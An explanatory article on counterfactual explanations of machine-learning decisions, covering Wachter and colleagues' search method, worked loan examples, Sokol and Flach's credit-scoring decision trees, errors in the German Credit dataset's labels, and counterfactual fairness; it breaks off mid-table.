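# Counterfactual explanations of AI decisions: what they reveal and what they fail to show

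## What a counterfactual explanation is

Banks, employers and hospitals use AI systems to classify people and cases, such as whether a borrower is a good credit risk or whether a mole looks suspicious. Many of these systems are machine-learning models, programs whose rules come from fitting thousands or millions of numbers to past examples. Researchers call such a model a black box because nobody can tell from those numbers why it reached a particular decision. The field of explainable AI tries to explain these models' outputs.

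A counterfactual explanation, one of that field's most popular tools, explains a model's output by presenting a changed version of the input that makes the model give a different output. For example, if a bank's model refuses an applicant who has €2,000 in savings, a counterfactual explanation could be "the application was refused; with €7,000 in savings, it would have been approved." The 
explanation takes the form "the prediction is A; had these features been different, it would have been B," where a feature is one item of the input, such as income or age. A sentence of this form is also called a class-contrastive counterfactual statement, because it contrasts two classes, which are the outputs the model chooses between.

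### Why A and not B

A counterfactual explanation is contrastive because it explains why the model made one decision rather than another. For example, a refused loan applicant learns what would have turned this refusal into an approval. Knowing only that the bank's model uses income, savings and past defaults would help the applicant understand refusals in general.

Most of the evidence that people want the narrower question answered comes from outside computer science. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and criticized researchers in explainable AI for relying mostly on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. The first finding he lists is that people ask why an event P happened rather than Q, even when they don't mention Q. Following the philosopher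 Peter Lipton, he calls P the fact and Q the foil.

What counts as a good answer depends on the foil. In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door, and someone asks why. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since her being hot would explain both equally well. In a second example, a program labels pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. If someone asks why it labelled a picture a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs. Bees and flies also have six legs, but the answer only has to rule out a spider. Lipton argues that this makes contrastive questions easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases and not the other causes. Miller's later *Contrastive Explanation*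 (2018) formally requires a proper answer to cite a causal difference between fact and foil.

For a classifier, the fact is the output the model gave, the foil is an output it did not give, and the explanation is a difference in the input that separates the two. A lender's model has only two outputs, so the foil is obvious. With a hundred outputs, someone has to choose the foil, and Miller warns that people often leave it implicit and that getting them to state it may be infeasible. Asking "why P rather than not-P?" doesn't help either, since answering that means giving all the causes of P, as Lipton showed.

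Some philosophers do not accept that all explanation is contrastive. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber recognise plain-fact questions, which have no implicit foil, are typically asked out of curiosity, and call for an unbroken causal chain. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) note in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that David-Hillel Ruben also doubts the contrastive thesis, and thinks traditional theories could accommodate it if it were true. These doubts matter little for a refused applicant, because she expected or hoped for the other outcome, and Van Bouwel and Weber agree that surprise typically prompts contrastive questions. The doubts matter more for an engineer who wants to know how the model works, because that is a plain-fact question, which a counterfactual does not answer.

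### The proposal of 2017

The idea entered explainable AI in its present form when Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people counterfactuals for automated decisions. Lawyers were then arguing over whether European data protection law contains a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues held that a decision can be explained without exposing the workings of the model, though much of that argument assumed otherwise. Exposing them is technically hard, may give away trade secrets and doesn't help most people understand the decision. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her it would have made an offer at £45,000, which she can use without knowing how the model works.

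They had three uses in mind: understanding why a decision was made, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what to change to get a better result next time. Their general definition gives the listed features new values and requires all other features to stay the same.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" acknowledged, before later critics did, that a counterfactual reveals little about the inside of a model. In the literature of the time, it notes, an explanation usually meant an attempt to convey the internal state or logic of an algorithm, whereas a counterfactual describes a dependency on external facts. Its conclusion states that counterfactual explanations "do not attempt to clarify how decisions are made internally". The paper adds that a counterfactual may not be enough where it is important to understand how a system functions, and that it does not supply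 the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for bias.

### How the search works

Somebody still has to find the changed input. Training a model means holding the examples fixed and adjusting the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs match the known answers. Wachter and colleagues turn this round. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output reaches a chosen target, while keeping the input as close as possible to where it started. In symbols, they look for the x′ that minimises

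λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data and x′ is a candidate for the changed input. The model is f, so f(x′) is its output for the candidate, and y′ is the desired output. The squared term is zero when f(x′) equals y′ and grows quickly as they move apart. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the real data and the candidate. λ (lambda) sets how much weight the squared term gets relative to that distance.

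The distance that Wachter and colleagues settle on adds up the changes feature by feature, after dividing each by a measure of how much that feature varies between people:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The index k runs over the features, xₖ is the person's real value for feature k, and x′ₖ is the candidate's value. The vertical bars drop the sign, so a rise and an equal fall count the same. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance between the values in a set of people and the median of those values. Dividing by it puts euros and years on one scale. A change of €1,000 counts for little where savings vary widely and for a lot where everyone has about the same. Adding absolute changes instead of squared ones also favours answers that alter only one or two features, which makes the explanation shorter.

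Wachter and colleagues start from some input and a modest λ, then use an optimiser (a program that improves a guess in small steps) to find the x′ with the lowest total. If the output is still too far from the target, they raise λ and solve again until it is close enough. Because the optimiser can get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, they repeat the run from several random starting points and keep the best result.

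A counterfactual is valid if running the model on the changed input produces a different output. A valid counterfactual is minimal if no smaller change, under the stated measure of distance, would also change the output. A minimal counterfactual lies at the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the model's output switches from one class to the other.

### One lender, three explanations

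A small invented lender shows how much hangs on the words "under the stated measure". It approves an application if

2 × income + savings − 3 × defaults

is at least 10, with income in units of €10,000 and savings in units of €1,000. An applicant has an income of 3, savings of 2 and one default. Her score is 6 + 2 − 3 = 5, and the lender refuses her. She is five points short.

Suppose first that the median absolute deviations are 1 for income, 4 for savings and 1 for defaults. Gaining five points from savings alone takes five more units (€5,000), a distance of 5/4 = 1.25. Gaining them from income alone takes 2.5 more units, a distance of 2.5. Clearing the default adds three points at a distance of 1, and €2,000 more in savings adds the other two at a distance of 0.5, for a total distance of 1.5. All three counterfactuals are valid, but only the first, in which €5,000 more in savings leads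 to approval, is minimal.

The result also depends on λ. At λ = 0.1 the total is lowest with €3,750 more in savings, which raises the score only to 8.75, still a refusal. At λ = 1 the answer is €4,875, and at λ = 10 it is €4,987.50. As λ grows, the result approaches €5,000 without reaching it, so whoever runs the search has to decide what is close enough and round up.

If the lender stays the same but the deviations come from a different group of people, whose savings vary less (a median absolute deviation of 1), five units of savings lie at a distance of 5. The nearest counterfactual is then no default and €10,000 more income, at a distance of 2. If she cannot undo the default because it is on record, the nearest counterfactual that keeps the default is €25,000 more income, at a distance of 2.5. Researchers call a counterfactual actionable when it changes only things the person can change.

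| Savings MAD | May the default change? | Nearest counterfactual | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | €5,000 more savings | 1.25 |
| 1 | yes | no default, €10,000 more income | 2 |
| 1 | no | €25,000 more income | 2.5 |

All three are true of the same model and the same applicant. They differ because of the comparison group chosen and the decision about what she may change, neither of which is in the lender's formula. The second row also depends on a rule that nobody can have fewer than zero defaults. Without that rule, the search would return minus two-thirds of a default, at a distance of about 1.67.

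Different rules can also produce the same explanation. A second lender with a much cruder rule, approving anyone with at least €7,000 in savings, would give the first explanation word for word, so an applicant who hears it cannot tell which lender it came from.

Real models have similar problems. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest change to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. In an early draft, they measured the change by straight-line distance without rescaling the features. For a student with an exam score of 30.5 and a grade average of 3.3, the search returned 31.2 and 4.4. Grade averages span a narrow range, so even this very large change in grades counted as a small distance.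 When they divided each feature by its standard deviation, the search returned an exam score of 33.0 and left the grade average at 3.3. The search had also treated race, recorded as 0 or 1, as a continuous number and produced a value of −0.65. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

In the published version, with the distance based on median absolute deviations, the counterfactuals for two of the five students shown, both black, included being white as well as having a higher exam score. Wachter and colleagues take this to show that the prediction depends on race, which is often a protected attribute, meaning one on which the law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. They are right about those two students, but a feature's absence from the nearest counterfactual is no evidence that the model ignores it. The invented lender puts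 its largest weight on defaults, yet the first counterfactual in the table does not include them.

Later work has added more ways to measure distance without settling which to use. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that existing methods that rank candidates by distance all follow one scheme and differ in the distance they use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists half a dozen commonly used distances and notes that the choice significantly affects the results.

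Researchers want more from a counterfactual than closeness to the original input. The benchmark library *CEL* (2026) scores methods on validity, proximity (the distance), sparsity (the share of features changed) and plausibility (how well the changed input fits the pattern of real data). Plausibility matters because a change can be valid and minimal and still be useless as an explanation. For example, someone can often flip an image classifier's output by altering many pixels so slightly that no person would notice. Computer scientists call this an adversarial perturbation, and Wachter and colleagues point out that it is a counterfactual by a different name. It can fail as an explanation, apparently because the altered picture is not quite like any real one. Researchers have not settled how to trade these qualities off, and according to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static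 and Evolving Data* (2026), there are no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals beyond checking that they are valid.

### Other models, several answers, and hard cases

The search that Wachter and colleagues describe needs a differentiable model, one whose output changes smoothly enough with the input for the optimiser to calculate which way to step. Neural networks are differentiable, but a decision tree is not, because it puts a case through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an end point with a verdict. A tree allows a simpler search, in which a program visits every end point with the wanted verdict, works out the smallest change that would lead there, and keeps the smallest of all.

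Evolutionary search is a common choice when the searcher can only submit inputs and read outputs. It generates many altered inputs, keeps those that flip the output and stay close to the original, varies them again and repeats. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) instead translates the model, the distance measure and any side conditions into logical formulas for a general-purpose solver to solve. This suits many kinds of model, but the translation requires access to the model's program, not just its outputs.

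Several counterfactuals are often more useful than one. The lender's applicant might prefer clearing her default and saving €2,000 to saving €5,000, even though the first option is slightly further away by the formula. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering a diverse set, which they get with little extra work by starting the search from random points and keeping the different solutions it finds. Other methods build diversity into the search. The best known is probably DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) counts among the most prominent methods in the area.

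None of this guarantees finding the closest counterfactual. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, collected the known results on how hard it is to compute. Efficient algorithms exist for single decision trees, simple linear models like the invented lender's, and monotonic models, in which raising a feature never lowers the output. The problem is NP-hard for standard neural networks, ensembles that pool many models, and most versions of nearest-neighbour classification, which labels a case by its most similar past cases. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time as the instances grow.

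Finding a counterfactual that is nearly the closest can also be computationally hard. Assuming that P and NP differ, as most of the field does, Artelt and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm for simple neural networks, sums of decision trees or nearest-neighbour models can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the best score on the Wachter objective. These are worst-case results, mostly for yes-or-no features. Everyday cases may well be easier, and continuous features such as income are largely unexplored. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a reasonable counterfactual rather than the best one.

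Anyone with access to the model can check that a counterfactual is valid, meaning that the change alters the decision, by running the model once on the changed input. Checking that the change is the smallest possible requires ruling out every closer input. When a bank that uses a neural network calls €5,000 "the smallest change", it is usually reporting the smallest change its search found, so the recipient can't conclude that a smaller one wouldn't work.

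### The model and the world

"The model would have approved her application if the savings figure had been €5,000 higher" follows from the model's arithmetic. "If she had saved €5,000 more, she would have got the loan" is a different claim, though it sounds similar, because getting the money could have changed her other finances. Working extra shifts would also have raised her income, and borrowing the money would have added a debt.

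The second sentence is a causal counterfactual, the kind philosophers have long used to define causation. On the account that Miller traces to Hume and David Lewis, C caused E if E would not have happened without C. Researchers work out such claims with structural causal models, which are sets of equations for how each variable depends on the others, so that a change in one carries through to the rest. The search that Wachter and colleagues use has no such equations. It changes some features and leaves the others as they were, as if all were independent. Artelt and colleagues call the standard definition non-causal for this reason, and note that the causal models needed to account for these dependencies are often unknown in practice.

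Wachter and colleagues intended a counterfactual explanation to describe how a model's output depends on its input, even if the world works differently. They borrow their notion of explanation from the theory of knowledge and put the model in the place of a person who holds a belief. On this view, q explains a person's belief in p if the person would stop believing p were q false, whether or not q has anything to do with p. In their example, a woman trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. It can be true that she would not trust him if he were not a Capricorn, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty.

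Wachter and colleagues also defend the independence assumption. Their defence is good when a person is checking a decision for mistakes in her records. She wants to know which entries mattered, and errors in records can reasonably be treated as independent, since a clerk who mistypes her savings does not change her income. The defence is weaker when she wants advice. Wachter and colleagues concede that a higher income gained through a change of career may bring other changes that make the guidance unreliable. In one of their examples, which uses a network that predicts diabetes risk, the search found that a certain woman would have a score of 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3. This correctly describes the network, but it gives her no reason to think that changing her insulin level would change her chance of falling ill.

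### Feature-importance scores

The main alternative to a counterfactual explanation is a list of feature weights. A feature-importance method gives each feature a number for how much it matters to the output, typically by fitting a linear model to the black box's behaviour near the case being explained. In the best-known versions, the number is a sensitivity, which is roughly how much the output changes when the feature changes slightly.

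Mittelstadt and colleagues adapt an example from Miller to show why a single number can't capture a feature's importance. Someone believes that a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If she learns that it has three wings, she still thinks it is a bee, since a bee can lose a wing, but if she learns that it has two, she may decide it is a fly. The importance of wings therefore depends on how much their number changes. She will decide it is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings, so the importance of each feature also depends on the other. A counterfactual avoids this problem by specifying a complete alternative, such as eight legs and no wings, and giving the classification for it.

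In an appendix, Wachter and colleagues fit straight lines to a wavy curve of scores, all around the same point but over narrower or wider stretches. Some lines slope up and others slope down, so the advice on which way to move changes with the width of the stretch. One line predicts that a value of −2.5 would bring the score down to −10, but the true score there is 91.5. The counterfactual, a value of 2.15, reaches the target.

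Weights can reveal more than a counterfactual, though. The invented lender's model is linear, so its three weights and its threshold describe it completely, and an applicant who had them could work out every counterfactual herself, using any distance measure. She could not recover any of the weights from "with €5,000 more in savings, approved". Wachter and colleagues accept this and call the two approaches generally incomparable, because a counterfactual doesn't help someone who wants to know the local slope. They claim only that, of the two, just the counterfactual gives some indication of whether a refused applicant should reapply after a pay rise.

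## Credit-scoring decision trees

Counterfactuals can help the people who build or audit a model as well as the people it classifies. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, used them to look for faults in credit scoring. They trained decision trees on two public data sets and wrote a program that explains the trees' predictions with class-contrastive counterfactual statements, which describe how the input would have to differ for the tree to predict another class.

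The German Credit data describe 1,000 loans from the 1970s, 700 that went well and 300 that did not, with 20 facts about each loan and its borrower. The Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO), an American credit-scoring company, released the second data set in 2018 for a public challenge to build explainable models. It covers 10,459 customers who asked for a home equity line of credit, according to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020). The task is to predict whether a customer was ever more than 90 days overdue within 24 months.

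Users could question Sokol and Flach's system by typing in a chat window or speaking to a voice assistant such as Amazon Alexa. They could ask for the shortest explanation, one that used or avoided a particular feature, or one they could act on. They could also ask whether the prediction was fair. A tree has no information about fairness or about what people can change, so Sokol and Flach labeled which features are actionable (the number of credit cards, for instance, but not age) and which are protected attributes.

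Sokol and Flach showed the system to visitors at a local research festival, to postgraduate students and to researchers at an AI conference. They report only impressions from these demonstrations, not measurements, so they have evidence about the trees but not about how well people understood the answers.

### Listing every counterfactual

The small invented decision tree below has five leaves, the end points that hold its verdicts.

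| Leaf | Conditions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | savings at least €5,000, request at most €10,000 | approve |
| 2 | savings at least €5,000, request over €10,000 | refuse |
| 3 | savings under €5,000, income under €30,000 | refuse |
| 4 | savings under €5,000, income at least €30,000, request at most €4,000 | approve |
| 5 | savings under €5,000, income at least €30,000, request over €4,000 | refuse |

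An applicant with €2,000 in savings and an income of €25,000 asks for €6,000 and lands in leaf 3, a refusal. Only leaves 1 and 4 are approvals. To reach leaf 1, she needs savings of at least €5,000, since her request is already small enough. To reach leaf 4, she needs an income of at least €30,000 and a request of at most €4,000. Every counterfactual for her must therefore include one of those two sets of changes. Sokol and Flach's program can guarantee that this list is complete because it reads the tree's structure, whereas a search through a neural network usually can't guarantee this.

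A year earlier, Sokol and Flach's *Conversational Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions Through Class-contrastive Counterfactual Statements* had described how the program chooses among the leaves. It measures the distance between every pair of leaves by the feature changes needed to get from one to the other, so it favours the shortest statement. Here leaf 1 is one change away and leaf 4 is two, so the applicant would hear about her savings.

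The same paper disputes the common view that a decision tree explains itself because anyone can read off the path to a verdict. In a large tree the path is a long list of conditions, and the list doesn't show which of them mattered. Even a short path can mislead. The example applicant's path, "savings under €5,000 and income under €30,000", suggests that a higher income would help, but raising only her income to €30,000 would move her from leaf 3 to leaf 5, which is also a refusal.

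### Rules that run the wrong way

The tree declined a loan to one applicant in the German data who had less than 100 in savings. According to the counterfactual, it would have accepted the application with more than 100 in savings, no savings account, or savings of unknown status. Sokol and Flach point out that an applicant would therefore do better to hide a savings account, or not have one, than to have a small balance.

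Part of the problem is in the data. The savings column puts "unknown" and "no savings account" in the same category, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R. If many people in that category kept money at other banks, their good repayment record would also help applicants with no savings at all. The sample may add to the problem because it contains only loans that the bank made, and borrowers who got a loan without savings may have had something else in their favour. Checking this would require records that separate "unknown" from "none", and ideally information about the people the bank turned away, but the public data contain neither.

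In another case, the tree declined a loan request for 836 but would have accepted one for 663 or less, or for between 883 and 1,285. This rule is non-monotone: as the amount rises, the verdict switches from yes to no and back again. Sokol and Flach note that this happens often with decision trees and that the person training the model may overlook it. It happens because the training program picks, at each step, the question that best separates good loans from bad ones among the cases that have reached that point, and nothing keeps a later question about the amount consistent with an earlier one. A few bad loans between 663 and 883 could create the gap. A developer should count the training loans in that range, then retrain with a larger minimum number of cases per leaf and see whether the gap remains.

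Sokol and Flach's program prints the loan amounts in pounds, though the loans were in German marks. Someone also put the bank's real amounts through an undisclosed transformation before publication, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the data. The transformation was monotonic, so it cannot have created the gap, but the real amount behind the figure of 836 is unknown.

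For one person in the FICO data, the tree predicted "bad" but would have predicted "good" if the person had 10 or fewer satisfactory trades (credit accounts in good standing) instead of 20. The tree therefore rated this person worse for having more accounts in good standing. This is the oddest rule in the FICO data, but Sokol and Flach do not remark on it. They present the explanation as an ordinary example of one that is short and understandable, which suggests how easily a strange rule can go unnoticed when the wording is clear.

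FICO had tried to prevent such rules. According to Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, FICO asked entrants for models that were monotone in several variables. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) adds that predicted risk had to rise with some features and fall with others, and that some features had no required direction. In *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022), predicted risk falls as satisfactory trades increase. An ordinary decision tree has no such restriction, and FICO writes in *Trusted AI* that traditional machine-learning models are fully monotone only by "dumb luck".

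The counterfactual does not show whether the tree picked up noise or a real pattern. Someone with 20 satisfactory accounts has at least 20 accounts in total, and among people with other marks against them, having that many could go with more missed payments. The data also code missing information as −7, −8 and −9. If the tree treated these codes as ordinary numbers, it would group people with no usable record with those who have 10 or fewer accounts. Sokol and Flach do not report how they handled the codes. A developer could set those people aside, compare repayment records on either side of the cutoff, and retrain the tree so that more satisfactory accounts can never count against an applicant.

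Fixing the direction in which an input can move the score probably reduces accuracy only slightly. *Rethinking Log Odds* compared XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, with and without such monotone constraints on 24 lending and bankruptcy datasets, 13 of them subsets of one lender's records. The constraints typically lowered AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen good borrower, by 0.002.

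### The sex column

Sokol and Flach's system also found an applicant to the German lender whose outcome would have changed if she had been a man of any marital status instead of a married, separated or divorced woman. They present this as disparate treatment, in which changing a protected attribute changes the decision. A reader cannot tell from the explanation whether being a woman helped or hurt her. If the labels were right, the explanation would still prove that the tree treated her differently because of her sex.

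In November 2019, ten months after Sokol and Flach presented their paper, the UCI Machine Learning Repository received an edition of the dataset with corrected labels, by the statistician Ulrike Grömping. According to its description, the widely used version has "severe errors in the coding information". One column combines sex and marital status, and its code 2 covers both single men and women who are not single, so nobody can recover a borrower's sex from it. In the old list of labels, which RDocumentation's *GermanCredit* reproduces, the second category is divorced, separated or married women. Sokol and Flach's example uses the same words, so the applicant their system addressed as a woman may have been a single man.

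The counterfactual still proves that the tree's output depends on the column, but not that the column records sex. The tree works with codes and would give the same outputs whatever the labels were, so more counterfactuals would not have exposed the mistake. Grömping found it by consulting older German-language sources on the data. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that she also found the code for foreign workers reversed, so an explanation that used the old labels would have named the wrong group.

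Researchers kept using the column as a record of sex. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) splits it into separate columns for sex and marital status. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) counts 310 women and 690 men, and *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) still lists gender as an attribute. If the corrected coding is right, the "women" in such studies include an unknown number of single men.

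### Direct dependence and proxies

If a lender records sex correctly, an auditor can run the model on an application, change only the applicant's sex, run it again and compare the outputs. A single changed output in this paired-input test proves that the model depends directly on sex. With a decision tree, the auditor can also prove that the model doesn't depend directly on sex by checking that no question in the tree uses that column, because changing it then can't alter any decision.

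A decision tree that passes a paired-input test can still discriminate through proxies, which are other features that carry information about the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) gives height and postcode as examples. A tree that refused everyone under 170 centimetres would refuse far more women than men, but it would pass every paired-input test on sex because the test doesn't change height.

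Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, tried to close this gap with a causal model. Instead of changing the protected attribute and holding everything else fixed, they change it and let the change carry through to whatever it influences. A model is counterfactually fair to a person if its prediction would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In symbols, for every possible prediction y and every other group a′,

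P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected attribute, X stands for the person's other recorded features, and U stands for unobserved background causes. The arrow means setting A to a value and letting the consequences follow. Both sides describe the same person, whose real data are x and a. To do the calculation, the auditor estimates U from the person's data, sets A to the other value, and works out the new features and prediction from the causal model's equations.

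Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. The insurer can see the car's colour but not the driver's aggressiveness.

Suppose a car's redness equals the driver's aggressiveness, plus 1 if the driver belongs to a particular racial group. A member of that group with an aggressiveness of 2 drives a car with a redness of 3. One insurer ignores race and sets the price equal to redness. Another subtracts the race term from redness, so its price equals aggressiveness.

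| Price equals | Actual price | Race changed, car kept | Race changed, car changes too |
|---|---|---|---|
| redness | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| redness minus the race term | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The paired-input test compares the first two prices in each row. The insurer that ignores race passes, although it charges this driver 1 extra because race and colour are linked, and the other insurer fails, although it charges only for aggressiveness. The causal test compares the first price with the last and gives the opposite result for both insurers. Kusner and colleagues show that in a linear model of this kind, an ordinary regression on both race and colour amounts to pricing by aggressiveness, so leaving race out can introduce unfairness.

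They also tried the idea on predicting the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students. Leaving out race and sex did not make the predictions counterfactually fair with respect to race, because the model still used entrance scores and earlier grades, which race had influenced. Their two models designed to be fair were somewhat less accurate, with typical errors of 0.918 and 0.929, compared with 0.894 for the model without race and sex and 0.873 for the model that used everything. The fairness test assumed that their causal model of the students was correct.

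That assumption is the method's weak point. Kusner and colleagues concede that many sets of causal equations fit the same data, and that even experiments on every variable could not in general show which set is right. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that someone must first decide which alternative worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* claims that the result comes close to demographic parity, a much simpler standard under which a model gives each group the same rate of favourable predictions.

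Even so, the causal test addresses a kind of discrimination that a paired-input test cannot detect, and it makes an auditor's assumptions explicit enough for others to dispute. It would not have supported the finding about the German tree, because it too requires data on each person's sex.

### From one applicant to the whole tree

Sokol and Flach warn that a counterfactual holds only for the case it explains, but that people tend to generalise from it. In the invented tree, savings of €5,000 would get the applicant who wants €6,000 approved, but someone with €8,000 in savings who wants €12,000 would still be refused. Chen and colleagues point out that customers may see a lender refuse one person for having too many accounts open while the same model accepts another person with just as many.

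In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper work out what properties a counterfactual needs to support a general claim. They find five types of counterfactual. They distinguish local explanations, which concern one input, from global ones, which concern every input that gets a certain output. They also distinguish necessary reasons ("if this had not been so, the output would have been different") from sufficient reasons ("if this had been so, the output would have been different"). Their example is a model that decides where to take a friend. It chooses the beach on hot days. It chooses the mountains if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. It chooses the cinema if the friend likes reading and the day isn't hot, and in all remaining cases.

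| Type | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | No input without this value gets the output | Without heat, never the beach |
| Local necessary | Any other value here changes this input's output | Mild day, climber: any other weather, not the mountains |
| Global sufficient | No input with these values gets the output | With heat, never the cinema |
| Local sufficient, sceptical | As above, using only values this input lacks | Freezing day, reader: with heat, not the cinema |
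| Local sufficient, credulous | These new values change this input's output | Freezing day, reader: if a skier, not the cinema |

The credulous type of counterfactual gives the weakest guarantee. For example, a friend who likes skiing avoids the cinema on a freezing day but not on a mild one. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce credulous counterfactuals, and Sokol and Flach's statements appear to be credulous too.

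A decision tree makes it easy to find a global explanation. The full path to leaf 1 in the invented tree is a global sufficient reason because anyone with at least €5,000 in savings who asks for at most €10,000 avoids a refusal. The applicant hears only about savings because she already meets the other condition. Amgoud and Cooper prove that every credulous explanation is what remains of some global one after removing the values that the person already has. A lender could print the whole path, which would be longer but would stop the applicant from assuming that €5,000 in savings is enough for any loan.

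Amgoud and Cooper prove that no explanation method can at once return an answer for every input, use only values that the input lacks, and guarantee a different output whatever the other features are. Suppose a lender approves people who have either a guarantor or a savings account, but not both. Someone with neither would get the loan by finding a guarantor, but the rule "anyone with a guarantor is approved" is false for people who also have savings. "Anyone with savings is approved" is likewise false for people who also have a guarantor, and an applicant who acquired both would still be refused.

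Chen and colleagues accept a weaker kind of generality. Their program looks for rules that hold for every matching person in the data. One such rule is that their model predicts a high risk of default for all 700 people whose external risk estimate is below 63 and whose revolving burden (roughly, the share of their credit limits in use) is above 73. Requiring rules to hold for everyone they match protects customers from explanations that the lender's records contradict, but this rule does not show any of the 700 what would change the prediction.

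When an auditor finds a suspicious counterfactual, the most useful next step is to count how often the same change flips the verdict. With the German tree, the auditor could change the savings category in every record and count the flips in each direction. Sokol and Flach report no such counts, so their examples prove that the trees contain strange rules but don't show how many applicants those rules affect.

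### What the explanations give away

A counterfactual from a decision tree usually contains one of the tree's exact thresholds. The applicant in the invented example learns from her first counterfactual that the savings cutoff is €5,000, and from her second that there is an income cutoff of €30,000 and a cutoff of €4,000 for the amount requested. If the applicant who asked for €12,000 also learns that €10,000 would have been acceptable, the two applicants together know every threshold in the tree, but not yet how the tree combines them.

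Longer explanations reveal more of a model's conditions at once. One of Sokol and Flach's counterfactuals for the FICO data reveals four. The prediction would have been "good" with fewer than three instalment accounts with a balance, fewer than three revolving accounts with a balance, no accounts with a certain kind of late payment on record, and at most two loans in the past year.

Offering people several counterfactuals, so that they can choose the one that suits them, weakens one of the original arguments for counterfactuals, which was that a lender could explain a decision without giving away trade secrets. A single short counterfactual reveals little, but several help anyone who wants to copy the model or game it. Sokol and Flach point out that FICO keeps its scoring formula secret partly to prevent gaming. They ask how many explanations it would take to reconstruct a model, but they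 leave the answer to future work and do not attempt a reconstruction.

The privacy risk depends on the type of model. A counterfactual from a nearest-neighbour model can be a training record, which in lending means another customer's data. Sokol and Flach raise a similar concern about support vector machines, whose boundaries depend on a few training cases. A decision tree's thresholds reveal less about any one person.

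A lender could round its answers, for example by telling the applicant that €5,500 in savings would be enough. That counterfactual is valid and hides the exact cutoff, but it is no longer minimal, so an applicant who relied on it would save €500 more than she needed to. Chen and colleagues instead made the whole model open. Their entry to the FICO challenge sorts the 23 features into ten groups, turns each group into a small risk score, combines the scores and shows every step of the calculation. They report that it was as accurate as the other methods they tried. They also doubted that FICO would want to release such a model, and were not certain they had served the company's needs as well as those of its customers.

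## Advice to a refused loan applicant

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use an invented loan applicant to examine what someone can safely conclude from a bank's advice after a refusal. The applicant is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. The bank's model refuses her a loan, and the bank advises her to raise her balance to $14,000 and reapply. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply in two years.

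By the time the applicant's balance reaches $14,000, she will be 34, with an income of $55,000. The bank's counterfactual describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and the same balance. It is valid, but she will never match it on her plan, because she will get older while she saves. Whether the plan works depends on how the model treats people near the counterfactual, which the bank has not told her.

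### What she assumes

Günther and colleagues argue that her plan relies on two assumptions. The first, called monotonicity, is that exceeding the required change also works, so that a balance of $16,000 is as good as $14,000 and a higher income does no harm. The second is that the counterfactual is stable, meaning the advice will still hold after other changes, such as her getting two years older.

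Third, she may assume that similar applicants would get similar advice. For example, she might expect the bank to approve anyone aged 30 to 35 who earns $45,000 to $55,000 and has less than $5,000 in savings, once that person saves about $10,000 more. Günther and colleagues call this property stability around the input.

To state the three conditions exactly, let x be her data, x′ the counterfactual and f the model's score. The bank approves when the score is at least t.

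| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in feature j | Raising the feature further never brings back a refusal | f(x′ + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0 |
| Stability of the counterfactual | The model approves everyone in some box around the counterfactual | f(z) ≥ t for every z with l < z < u, where l < x′ < u |
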